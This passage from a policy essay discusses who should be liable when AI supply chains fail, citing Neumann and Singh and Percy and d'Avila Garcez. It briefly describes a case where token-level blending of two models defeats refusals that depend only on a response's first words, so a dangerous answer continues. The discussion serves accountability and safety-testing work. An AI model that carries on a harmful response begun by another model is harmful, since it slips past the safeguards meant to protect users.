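Research on AI supply chains supports part of this argument. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) compares these supply chains to a blended soup, a metaphor from earlier work. A diner may not be able to tell which ingredient tastes wrong, and the cause may be the combination itself. In the paper's example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines, a separate service labels the situation a crisis, and a language model responds to that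 label. The passing complaint leads to a formal report, even though each component did roughly what it was built to do.

Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine how components interact instead of testing only the model or only the finished application. Each company usually sees only the part it manages. Publishing a model's weights helps only somewhat, because the software around the model can remain hidden. In a token-level blend, the integrator is usually the only party that sees everything, which is a strong reason to give it the duty to test.

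The main objection to holding integrators liable is that many have little money and little influence over how their models behave. One person could build a chatbot that mixes two downloaded models. If that person can't pay, the user gets no compensation unless somebody else is also liable. The integrator also can't easily repair a model whose refusals depend on the first few words. The developer can, and one repair protects the users of every product built on the model. If a repair costs the developer $1 million and a thousand integrators would otherwise each spend $20,000 on workarounds, the repair saves $19 million overall.

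Members of the European Parliament who want a new liability law make a similar argument. Stanciuc reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. The comparison works well for a chatbot from one company, but in the Vienna case each developer could reply that its model was safe until somebody combined it with another developer's.

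Developers also can't test every combination. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, each of which can be mixed in any number of proportions. If a developer had to answer for all of them, it might stop publishing its models, or forbid mixing in its licence and leave the problem to integrators who ignore the ban.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, propose dividing responsibility along the supply chain. Each company would answer for its own contribution and pass on assurances about it through documents, certificates and contracts. They consider the leading AI developers important because those developers can often see and fix problems fastest, but they don't think other companies can hand all their duties to the leading developers. Users would also bear some responsibility for misuse.

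The proposal works best when the contributions can be separated. In the Vienna case, both developers could accurately certify that their model refuses the question 99% of the time, and the company that relied on both certificates would still have an unsafe chatbot. This blend is closer to Neumann and Singh's soup than to a chain of certified parts.

The two ideas can be combined if the certificates also include a figure for how often a model continues a dangerous response that it did not begin. The developer could fairly answer for hiding or misreporting that figure. The integrator would answer to the user for the mixed output and could recover money from a developer whose figure was wrong.

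This division of responsibility wouldn't help a user if the integrator were bankrupt and the developers had reported everything correctly. Compulsory insurance for integrators would help, although insurers might refuse to cover a blend that nobody had tested. The Product Liability Directive lets member states compensate people who can't collect from anybody, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.
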